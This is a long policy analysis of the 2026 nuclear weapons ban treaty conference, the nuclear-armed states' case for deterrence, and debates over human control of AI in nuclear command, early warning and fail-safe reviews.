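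A UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027, and the World Health Organization is updating its own assessment for the first time in over thirty years. Juva asked the members to support both studies and to renew the mandate of the treaty's Scientific Advisory Group.

### A risk that adds up

In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that total elimination was "the only guarantee" against nuclear weapons being used again, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The reasoning is based on probability. If the chance of nuclear use in any one year is a constant p, the chance of at least one use in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows, even if p is small.

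Governments are planning to keep nuclear weapons for decades. Laura Boldrini, a member of the Italian parliament, told a campaigners' meeting before the conference that states were buying systems meant to operate until 2085 and in some cases beyond 2100. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports her speech and ICAN's estimate that spending on nuclear arsenals rose 19 percent in 2025 to $118.8 billion. That is about 4 percent of the world's military spending.

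Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear weapons being used is 1 percent a year. The chance of at least one use between now and 2100 would be about 52 percent. If AI raised the yearly figure to 1.5 percent, the total would be about 67 percent. If AI made early warning more reliable and halved the yearly figure to 0.5 percent, the total would still be about 31 percent. The members' case for abolition therefore doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, though better software would weaken it.

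This argument has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows p, and campaigners tend to describe it with more confidence than they have grounds for. ICAN writes that the risk of nuclear use is "arguably" the highest since the Second World War, which would put 2026 above the Cuban missile crisis. Juva cited the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the judgement of a panel of experts, not a measurement. Second, the formula assumes that p is constant. If governments kept cutting the yearly risk fast enough, the total could stay low indefinitely, so the fact that some risk remains does not by itself mean that disaster will come. The members can reply that spending, threats and the loss of arms control treaties all suggest the risk is rising.

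Abolition would also carry risks, such as a race to rebuild the weapons in a crisis, and a full comparison would have to include them.

### AI in the members' argument

Mexico has explained the AI part of the case in the most detail. On 29 November, the day before the conference opened, ICAN held its Nuclear Ban Forum at Riverside Church in New York. Braulio Fausto, who handles disarmament at Mexico's UN mission, told the forum that fast AI processing could shorten the time for decisions, leaving less room to deliberate and calm a crisis. He added that AI systems could carry biases and false information directly into a military response.

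Fausto also made a point that El-Kassis did not. In a crisis, a government already has to work out what its rival intends. Once both sides use AI, it also has to keep track of how complicated software behaves, which depends on the data and the setting. If a radar operator sees a rival's bombers take off, the cause could be an order from the rival's capital or a bad sensor reading there. The operator's own software may also be wrong. This worry is more specific than "unpredictability", and it would apply even if people made every launch decision.

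He also granted, as Karim reports, that AI could improve security by giving a clearer picture of events, handling huge amounts of data and identifying threats more accurately. El-Kassis's reported remarks on AI contained no such concession. Whether AI does more to improve security or to weaken it is an empirical question for Mexico, and Fausto's talk did not settle it.

Boldrini was less careful when she said, speaking of autonomous weapons, that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, or adults from children. Image recognition software can often tell an adult from a child. Civilian status is harder to recognize, because it depends on what a person is doing and why. Neither distinction has much to do with nuclear command, because a nuclear weapon would kill everyone nearby.

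Austria, Mexico and ICAN hosted a side event on AI in nuclear command during the conference. The General Assembly had already passed resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, with broad support on 1 December 2025. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk but says that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit it.

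The campaigners differ on what to do about AI in the meantime. IPPNW wants a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons systems, alongside abolition through the ban treaty. Read strictly, that would keep AI out of early warning as well as launch decisions, and would give up the benefits Fausto mentioned. The Arms Control Association, an American group that also addressed the conference, asked for less. In its *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff urged the members to demand that a human stay "in the loop" in decisions on nuclear use. She also wanted the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states to hold technical talks on handling AI's risks and report regularly on their progress. Her proposal assumes that some AI will go into nuclear weapons systems.

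### The declaration of 4 December

The members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus on the last day, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration's title, translated here from the Japanese in the campaigner Kawasaki's *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), refers to strengthening the treaty's implementation amid instability, rising nuclear risks and imminent nuclear threats. The members also reaffirmed their resolve to deal with an "existential threat" to humanity, according to 洞口's report for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (2026).

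The treaty's members warned that building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command and early warning "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". They called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. An Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), quotes the warning and opens with the call for human control.

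El-Kassis had been firmer about the danger four days earlier, when he said that AI-driven processes raise the risk of miscalculation because of their speed, opacity and unpredictability. The members wrote "could", and the lines AP quotes do not explain how the danger would arise. A text that 75 governments must all accept usually includes only what none of them disputes, so the softer verb probably reflects the need for agreement rather than a lower estimate of the risk.

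El-Kassis, as reported, asked for no remedy on AI other than abolition, while the members asked states that reject their treaty for an interim safeguard. The Holy See did not block consensus, so it has now gone along with that request too, although the request is looser than the Holy See's own standard of "effective, self-aware and responsible" control.

The members also challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", which they said create unacceptable risks and undermine disarmament and global security. They do not mention AI in this passage, which Jiji Press (2026) quotes in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, or deterrence in the sentence on AI that AP quotes. In those lines, they call deterrence a fallacy and say that AI adds risk, but they do not argue, as El-Kassis did, that AI exposes a weakness in deterrence.

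They have little need for that argument, because if deterrence is a fallacy, it was one before anyone added machine learning to early warning systems. El-Kassis's claim is more useful for persuading people who think deterrence worked in the past, because it gives them a reason to expect deterrence to work less well from now on.

In the declaration, the members also argue from security, which nuclear-armed states usually invoke for their own side. They called nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state". Austria had led consultations among the members on this idea before their meeting in March 2025. A state outside any nuclear umbrella still bears part of the risk that deterrence fails, but has no say in how anyone manages that risk. AI strengthens the complaint, because such a state cannot inspect or test the software either.

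### Who came, and what they decided

AP counts 75 parties, 26 states that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers, almost 150 countries in all. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Fewer governments may have attended than AP counts, because its first two figures look like the treaty's complete membership lists, and it would be unusual for every state on them to send a delegation. Those figures add up to 101, close to the 99 parties and signatories that ICAN counted in its annual report for 2025. Catholic Culture's figure of 70 ratifications was correct early in 2024 but became outdated when Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Solomon Islands ratified that September.

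The members' most practical decision was to have the UN manage a programme that matches communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of money from governments, charities and others. They put off creating an international trust fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land, though they promised to work towards one. A fund could pay out according to need, whereas under the matching programme a community gets help only if a donor chooses it.

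The delay is also due to which states have joined. The treaty makes members that have tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping affected members, but no state that has tested them has joined. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries carried out tests, are members, so they have the duty to help the victims there.

Kawasaki also reports progress on verifying disarmament. The treaty leaves much of the verification process undecided. Its Article 4, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), instructs the members to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of a nuclear weapons programme. A nuclear-armed state considering joining would want to know who the inspectors would be, what they could see and, by now, whether that included the software in its command system.

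### Does the treaty affect states outside it?

None of the 75 members had nuclear weapons when the treaty came into force, and no state has dismantled any because of it. The Arms Control Association shares the treaty's goal, yet Flatoff told the members that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" and was not, by itself, an adequate response to nuclear risks. Pope Leo's phrase "largely symbolic" is only slightly harsher than Flatoff's assessment.

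Supporters answer that the treaty was always meant to influence states that haven't joined indirectly, first through stigma. If most of the world treats nuclear weapons as it treats poison gas, a government that threatens to use them loses respect and support. The earliest sign would be changes in diplomatic language, and the evidence for those is mixed. At the NPT review conference in May 2026, the fourth revised draft still referred to the ban treaty after negotiators had removed a number of stronger disarmament passages, according to a UN press release. Inter Press Service found few acknowledgements of the treaty there, but noted that the draft mentioned the human and environmental effects of nuclear testing for the first time. The conference then failed to agree on any document. Outside the conference, the treaty's own members complained on 4 December of roughly the opposite of stigma,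 "rhetoric that could normalize the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

The treaty forbids members to assist anyone in making nuclear weapons, and campaigners also use this ban to persuade banks and pension funds to drop the companies involved. In 2025 ICAN approached or influenced investors with almost 5 trillion in assets, only part of which would ever have been in weapons companies. A contractor that loses some shareholders still has a government as its customer, and governments spent 19 percent more on these arsenals that year. Divestment might have slowed the increase slightly, but the spending totals provide no evidence that it did.

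The treaty could do more through allies of the nuclear powers. Several European states host American nuclear weapons, and any that joined would have to have them removed and declare the removal to the UN. ICAN took its campaign to Belgium, Italy and Greece in 2025 for this reason. If even one host state joined, it would change military planning in a way that declarations cannot. So far allies have moved only a little, and sometimes away from the treaty. Germany sent observers to the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025. Australia's deputy speaker observed the 2026 conference. Japan did not attend, and Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima, criticised its absence at the Nuclear Ban Forum. Kawasaki describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its long-standing policy against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

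The slowest route is through customary international law, under which a rule can bind states that never signed a treaty if nearly all states follow it and believe the law requires them to. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that no such rule yet banned the use of nuclear weapons, partly because a number of states still relied on deterrence. More ratifications of the ban treaty strengthen the case for such a rule. But the nuclear-armed states have objected openly from the start, and international law generally exempts a state from a new customary rule if it objects persistently.

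Campaigners point to two recent events as evidence of influence. In the week before the conference, Britain opened an inquiry about veterans of its nuclear tests, and during the conference France moved to widen compensation for victims of its own tests. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told reporters that both governments knew this was a key issue for the meeting. AP reports that France has already expanded the law, while ICAN refers to a vote in the National Assembly, one of the French parliament's two chambers.

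The timing suggests a connection, but there are other explanations. British veterans have campaigned for decades, and France has had a compensation law since 2010, which people in French Polynesia have long called too narrow. AP quotes no British or French official linking either step to the conference. The ban treaty may well have helped by keeping attention on test victims and giving their advocates an international audience. Even so, both steps deal with harm from past explosions, and neither removes a warhead or changes how a government would decide to launch one. In March 2021, two months after the treaty came into force, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier planned to cut the stockpile to 180.

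### Landmines and cluster munitions

Supporters often compare the ban treaty with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but American behaviour still changed in some ways that encourage campaigners. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 after political and investor pressure.

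It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them, which it has not joined. The public campaign that produced the treaty also produced some of the restraint that people now credit to the treaty.

The restraint also weakened once governments felt threatened. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty over the following winter because of Russia. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) lists among the setbacks of the past several months both new threats that states will buy and spread cluster munitions and the nuclear-armed states' resistance to disarmament. A norm that weakens when states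 are afraid is a particular problem for nuclear weapons, because fear is the main reason states keep them.

The two older treaties also had an advantage from the start because many of their members owned the banned weapons and destroyed them, including tens of millions of mines. This showed other armies that they could manage without these weapons, and commanders had substitutes for minefields. No member of the ban treaty has given up nuclear weapons under it, and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence do not believe a substitute exists.

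The comparison fits the request about AI better than it fits abolition. A nuclear-armed state could commit itself to human control over launch decisions without joining the treaty or giving up any weapons, much as the United States stopped using mines without joining the mine ban treaty. It would lose little if it did not want automatic launch anyway. Outsiders would still have trouble verifying the commitment, as with any promise about command software.

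## The nuclear-armed states' case

Governments with nuclear weapons agree with the ban treaty's members that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about how to prevent one. At the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should deter aggression and prevent war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee I* (2026). Russia and China had made the same two statements with them in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

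### Peace between the major powers

On the day of the July 2017 vote on the ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The record partly supports them. Two world wars broke out within 25 years of each other, and no two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war since. Several governments went to war in 1914 expecting to win quickly. Nuclear weapons make that mistake less likely, because leaders can see in advance that even a winning army could not protect their capital.

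Other explanations for the same record include the memory of the Second World War and the growth of trade. Nuclear weapons did not stop China and the Soviet Union from fighting on their border in 1969, or India and Pakistan from fighting in 1999 and 2025. Those conflicts stayed limited, which defenders of deterrence count as a success and critics attribute partly to luck.

Both sides are weighing the deaths nuclear weapons prevent against the deaths they risk causing. Suppose the weapons cut the yearly chance of a major conventional war from q to r, and such a war would kill W people. Suppose they also create a yearly chance p of a nuclear war that would kill N people. Deterrence saves lives on average if (q − r) × W is greater than p × N.

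If deterrence cuts the chance of a war that kills 50 million people from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent, it saves an average of 750,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million, deterrence saves lives on balance as long as p, the yearly chance of nuclear war, stays below 0.75 percent. If famine from a nuclear winter raised the toll to a billion, p would have to stay below 0.075 percent, or about one chance in 1,300 each year. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones. But the case for deterrence depends heavily on the disputed research on nuclear winter, and anything that raised p, including AI, would weaken that case.

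Supporters of keeping nuclear weapons now often cite Ukraine. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. Ukraine never had the means to launch most of those warheads, so it gave up less than people sometimes suppose. Still, Russia has avoided open war with the NATO countries that arm Ukraine, and NATO has kept its own troops out of the fighting. Deterrence seems to have worked in both directions, but it also gave an invader some protection, which fits poorly with the promise that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes.

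### Objections to the ban treaty

In their 2017 statement, the three governments said the ban "cannot result in the elimination of a single nuclear weapon". That has been true so far, partly because all three have refused to join.

The nuclear-armed states have a stronger argument, which is that the ban treaty would put more pressure on democracies than on other governments. It works on nuclear-armed states mainly through voters, investors and reputation, which can move a government in London or Paris more easily than one in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. If campaigners succeeded only in democracies, the remaining arsenals would belong to the governments that care least about public opinion.

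Verification is another problem, and it gets harder as arsenals shrink. When two countries have 4,000 warheads each, one that hides ten gains little. If both are supposed to have none, one that hides ten can threaten the other's cities without risking nuclear retaliation. Inspectors would therefore have to find almost every warhead, including those in storage. They would also have to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how to build one. American and Russian inspectors have never done this. Under New START, they counted warheads on deployed missiles but not those in storage.

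South Africa is the best counterexample. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, and later let the IAEA check its records and facilities. But it disarmed unilaterally and had only six weapons to account for.

Belgium told the NPT conference that disarmament without verification "risks becoming disarmament without trust", and called for realism. Even states that want abolition accept part of this argument. Norway, speaking for a group that included Austria and Mexico as well as Britain, said that the capacity to make nuclear weapons "cannot go to zero". The group also said that disarmament is harder to reverse when states have a binding obligation to eliminate the weapons, which is an argument for something like the ban treaty.

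The American position on verification is inconsistent. In November 2025 the United States told a UN committee that it shared the goal of better verification, but voted against creating an expert group to work on it. American diplomats cited the group's cost and procedures, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India voted for the group despite several reservations.

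### Why NATO members and Japan stay out

Many governments without nuclear weapons reject the ban treaty because they rely on an ally's weapons for protection. NATO's policy is to remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. A member that joined the treaty could no longer encourage the United States to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

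These allies also argue that American protection prevents the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea ended a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under pressure from Washington, and polls regularly find that most South Koreans support building a national arsenal. If the ban treaty ended American protection while North Korea was still a threat, more states could acquire nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but it depends on how much allies trust the United States to risk its own cities for theirs, and some have doubted since the 1950s that it would.

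Japan's position is the most uncomfortable, because it is the only country to have suffered atomic bombing in war, yet it depends on American protection and has China, North Korea and Russia as neighbours. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution supporting the ban treaty. Its delegate nevertheless called the treaty important and said it could be regarded as "the final passage" to a world without nuclear weapons, according to the UN transcript. Japan argued that changing anything requires engaging with the states that have the weapons. However, observing the treaty's meetings would not oblige Japan to give up American protection.

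### Pledges about human control

None of this requires a government to trust AI with nuclear weapons, and several have promised not to. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the NPT's members that they would keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They repeated this at the 2026 conference and added that nobody should delegate the ultimate decision to AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed more narrowly on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

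Other steps come before and after the decision to launch. Suppose software examines satellite data and classifies a flash as a missile. A second program ranks the possible responses, and a president picks one from the list. The American–Chinese statement permits this because a person made the decision. Under the wider pledge, people must also take part in judging the flash, drawing up the options and passing on the order, if those steps count as "critical". The three governments did not define that word in the pledge or specify how much involvement is enough, so it is unclear whether an officer who looks at a screen and confirms what the software found would be sufficiently involved.

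Neither pledge keeps AI out of nuclear command or provides for inspections. Both are political statements that a later government can drop. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) listed the existing pledges and attributed the wider one to France and Britain, leaving out the United States. The omission may reflect uncertainty about the Trump administration, which had inherited the pledge from Biden. The administration adopted the pledge itself when it joined the 2026 statement.

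India said in November 2025, while explaining a vote at the UN, that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the American–Chinese statement, this assurance covers the decision but not early warning, planning or communications.

Russia is party to neither the Western pledge nor the American–Chinese one. In UN talks on autonomous weapons it has long argued that each state should decide for itself what human control involves. It also inherited a Soviet system known as Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts people in a bunker would still have had to act, so it could not have started a war alone. Perimeter shows that a government may want automation to guarantee retaliation rather than to decide faster.

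The General Assembly cited no pledge from Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would struggle to make promises about how it controls them. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may mean that officers would carry out orders prepared in advance. Even so, an automatic strike would leave less room for the careful human decision that other states' pledges describe.

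### The 2025 vote at the UN

Mexico led the drafting of resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from the Singapore research institute RSIS. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it. The resolution is not legally binding.

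Three Western opponents of the resolution had already promised human control, but the Assembly asked for more. It wanted human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, including the parts that only carry messages. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use.

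The United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Their description is fair. The Assembly mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament, but for command systems it lists only dangers, such as malfunctions, intrusion and invented outputs. India made a similar objection and said the UN should not stigmatise a whole technology.

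Some states without nuclear weapons also found the resolution unbalanced. Switzerland voted for it but thought it could have included more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Swiss delegate also complained that the text confused general computer faults with weaknesses specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The complaint about balance was therefore more than an excuse by governments protecting their arsenals. But it is a weaker reason for voting no, because India and Japan had much the same complaint and only abstained.

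Russia objected that the General Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. That would leave the timing to the governments under scrutiny. China abstained, though RSIS reports that its reasoning was close to that of the Western three.

Pakistan objected that the resolution covered too little, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. (An example would be AI that helped a rival find hidden missiles.) Pakistan also objected that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and how much they disclose. A weaker state may regard secrecy about those systems as part of its protection.

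Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the resolution had lost much of its ambition, and said the nuclear-weapon states had still chosen "to turn their back". Zimbabwe objected to the word "possible" in the title because it considered the risks real. The concessions did not get any nuclear-armed state to vote yes, though they probably helped with countries such as Switzerland.

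The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American warning about "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted no. Britain, France and China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so their reservations about the nuclear resolution did not mean they rejected every UN discussion of military AI.

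Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. On 3 November that year, Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reported that Mexico was promoting an initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction. As Foreign Minister Roberto Velasco described it, the initiative would go beyond the 2025 text by covering chemical and biological weapons, but it would apply only to decisions on use, not to the whole command system as the 2025 text did.

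### AI at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

The NPT conference in the spring of 2026 brought the five nuclear-weapon states together with most of the countries that want them to disarm. The countries without nuclear weapons made fairly similar requests about AI. Belgium, a NATO member, asked for meaningful human involvement in nuclear decisions. South Korea wanted all five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control, or reaffirm their commitment, and noted that 63 states had endorsed the principle at a summit in Seoul. Chile, a party to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, asked for effective human control until the weapons are gone.

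The Western three had presented human control as their own policy. Costa Rica, which presided over the negotiation of the ban treaty, told the conference that the laws of war require it. If they do, a government cannot end the obligation by changing its policy.

The conference reached no agreement on any of this. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page draft and did not put it forward for adoption. He said the main obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

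The NPT's members adopt a final document as a whole, so a dispute over one paragraph can block all of it. This was the third conference in a row to fail, after disputes over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015 and over Ukraine in 2022. Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons. The failure is awkward for the nuclear-armed states because they had long described the NPT as the proper place for the disarmament work that the ban treaty's members tried to do elsewhere.

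### Arsenals and arms control in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s and is now about 12,000. The United States and Russia account for most of the reduction, and many of the remaining warheads are retired and waiting to be dismantled. The table gives the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of the warheads available to military forces at the start of 2025, and it also shows how each arsenal is changing.

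| State | Warheads in military stockpiles | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,300 | Replacing Soviet-era missiles and developing new types of weapon |
| United States | about 3,700 | Replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers |
| China | about 600 | Growing fast; the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030 |
| France | about 290 | Increase announced |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | Ceiling raised to 260 |
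| India | about 180 | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Producing material for more |
| Israel | about 90 | Believed to be modernising |
| North Korea | about 50 | Producing material for more |

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so the two governments had lost most of their ability to check each other well before the limits expired. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no binding agreement. New Zealand told the NPT conference that a long era of stabilising cooperation between the two appeared to be over, with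 nothing to replace it.

El-Kassis began his speech with the expansion and modernisation of arsenals and the erosion of arms control, and these facts support him on both. The nuclear-armed states mostly accept them but blame one another. The United States told the NPT conference that its modernisation is mainly meant to replace ageing systems, while Russia has thousands of shorter-range weapons that New START never covered and China is building quickly. President Trump therefore wants any new treaty to include both countries. The American delegation cited stockpile data "as recently as September 2023", more than two years earlier, as evidence of its openness.

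China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also says the two countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before anyone asks it to join. This position was easier to accept when China had 200 warheads and did not seem to want more. China has not publicly explained why that minimum is rising so fast.

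France announced in March 2026 that it would increase its nuclear arsenal and stop publishing its size. The government presents the change as a response to a more dangerous Europe, and has offered its European allies a larger part in French deterrence. Belgium welcomes more transparency from nuclear-weapon states, and at the NPT conference it criticised China's "unchecked and opaque" build-up. French secrecy makes it harder for Europeans to press that criticism.

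American plans for missile defence give China and Russia another reason to build up their nuclear arsenals. Trump's Golden Dome project is meant to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including by Russia and China, partly with interceptors in orbit. Earlier administrations designed their defences against smaller threats such as North Korea and relied on deterrence against the two larger powers.

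Suppose China has 600 warheads and expects 120 to survive a first strike. If an American missile shield could stop half of those, 60 would get through. China could double its arsenal to get 120 through again, even if it had no wish to attack anyone. The shield can both protect Americans, as the United States says, and threaten Russia's and China's ability to retaliate, as those two countries say.

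This makes it hard to tell whether the "culture of power" explains the build-up. A government that wants to dominate and a government afraid of being attacked may buy the same missiles. The Holy See's account of the motives is therefore harder to prove than its premise about arsenals and treaties, which is well supported.

Golden Dome also exposes a gap in the pledges about AI. A rocket's engines burn for only a few minutes, so interceptors meant to hit it while they burn would have to rely heavily on software. If the software mistook a Russian space launch for an attack and an interceptor destroyed the rocket, Russia might take this as the first move in a war. The United States would have broken neither of its pledges, because both concern decisions to use nuclear weapons and the interceptors would not be nuclear.

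## The case for restricting AI before disarmament

Many arms control specialists want nuclear disarmament but don't think the world can wait for it before limiting AI. Disarmament would take decades even if talks began tomorrow, and armed forces are adopting AI now. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "integral" to the command's mission. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes this testimony as a reason for urgency in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), his talk at the Castel Gandolfo meeting that produced the Rome Declaration. He wants nuclear-armed governments to agree on limits among themselves.

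People who share this view disagree about whether the limits need a treaty. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration. Kimball thinks such policies are too easy to change and wants legislation and binding agreements. He points out that the American draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI promised human control over nuclear weapons, but that the published version omitted the promise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that international limits on AI are hard to verify, so each state should impose limits on itself.

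They also disagree about which uses to restrict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) treats AI output that people have time to check as less worrying than output for rapid decisions. By that test, software that predicts when a missile part will wear out is fairly safe, and software that recommends a response to an incoming attack is not. Kimball would also keep AI out of target selection for war plans, although officers draw up these plans in peacetime and have months to check them. His stricter rule makes sense if officers would miss the software's errors even with that much time, or if people should choose the targets themselves however good the software is.

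### What a promise of human launch authority leaves open

A government can keep a promise that a human will make the launch decision even if software filters the sensor data, ranks the options and drafts a recommendation that the president only approves. The promise does not answer any of the questions in the table. The rules in the last column are illustrations, not any organisation's programme.

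| Step | What the promise leaves open | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | What the software discards, and whether anyone can still see the original readings | Analysts always have a separate display of the unfiltered readings |
| Raising the alarm | How certain the software must be, and who chose that level | A named officer sets the level, and nobody changes it during a crisis |
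| Ranking the options | What the software counts as a good outcome, and whether waiting is on the list | People write the list in advance, and it always includes waiting |
| Drafting the advice | Whether the president sees the doubts and the rejected options | An adviser writes the advice and signs it |
| Deciding | How long the president has, and what happens if no answer comes | No answer means no launch |
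| Updating the software | Whether the version in use is the one that engineers tested | No update enters service without a new test |

Official definitions don't fill these gaps. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) cites the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if it needs a human operator's "selection and authorization" to engage specific targets. A president who approves the first item on a ranked list has authorised a strike, but it is debatable whether the president selected it. In 2024 the U.S. Congress required "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but this requirement doesn't cover the information that led to those decisions.

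The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has studied that earlier stage. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts after its science advisers warned that a human in the loop might not be enough if AI made the information that person received less reliable.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states have no shared definition of human control, which makes it harder to establish norms. Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Rules like those in the table would be harder to dismiss on that ground, because an engineer or an officer could tell whether a system followed them.

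### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways that an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised person could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. The Rome Declaration asked for such reviews, and NTI has promoted them since 2020. NTI's co-founder, Sam Nunn, had initiated an American review as a senator, which reported in 1992. According to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*, Congress ordered another in December 2021, and the reviewers finished it in 2024.

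A government that wanted to do this would first appoint an independent team and give it access to secret systems. The team would look for weaknesses in the weapons, the warning network and the chain of command, and recommend safeguards. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples: coded locks on weapons, physical switches that prevent a detonation even if other protections fail, and a rule that no single person can launch. The government would then decide what to adopt, and a new team would repeat the review some years later.

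AI makes the team's job harder. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams writes that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. These assumptions suit a coded lock, because engineers know what it should do and can test it with wrong codes. A machine-learning system's behaviour comes from data, so reviewers may have no design to compare it with, and a new version can behave differently from the one that passed review.

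The reviewers would also have to find where AI is being used. Williams says it is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting as well as command systems, and any of these could affect how a leader interprets a warning. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so a useful team would need both. The American review ended in 2024, so it didn't cover any AI the armed forces have adopted since.

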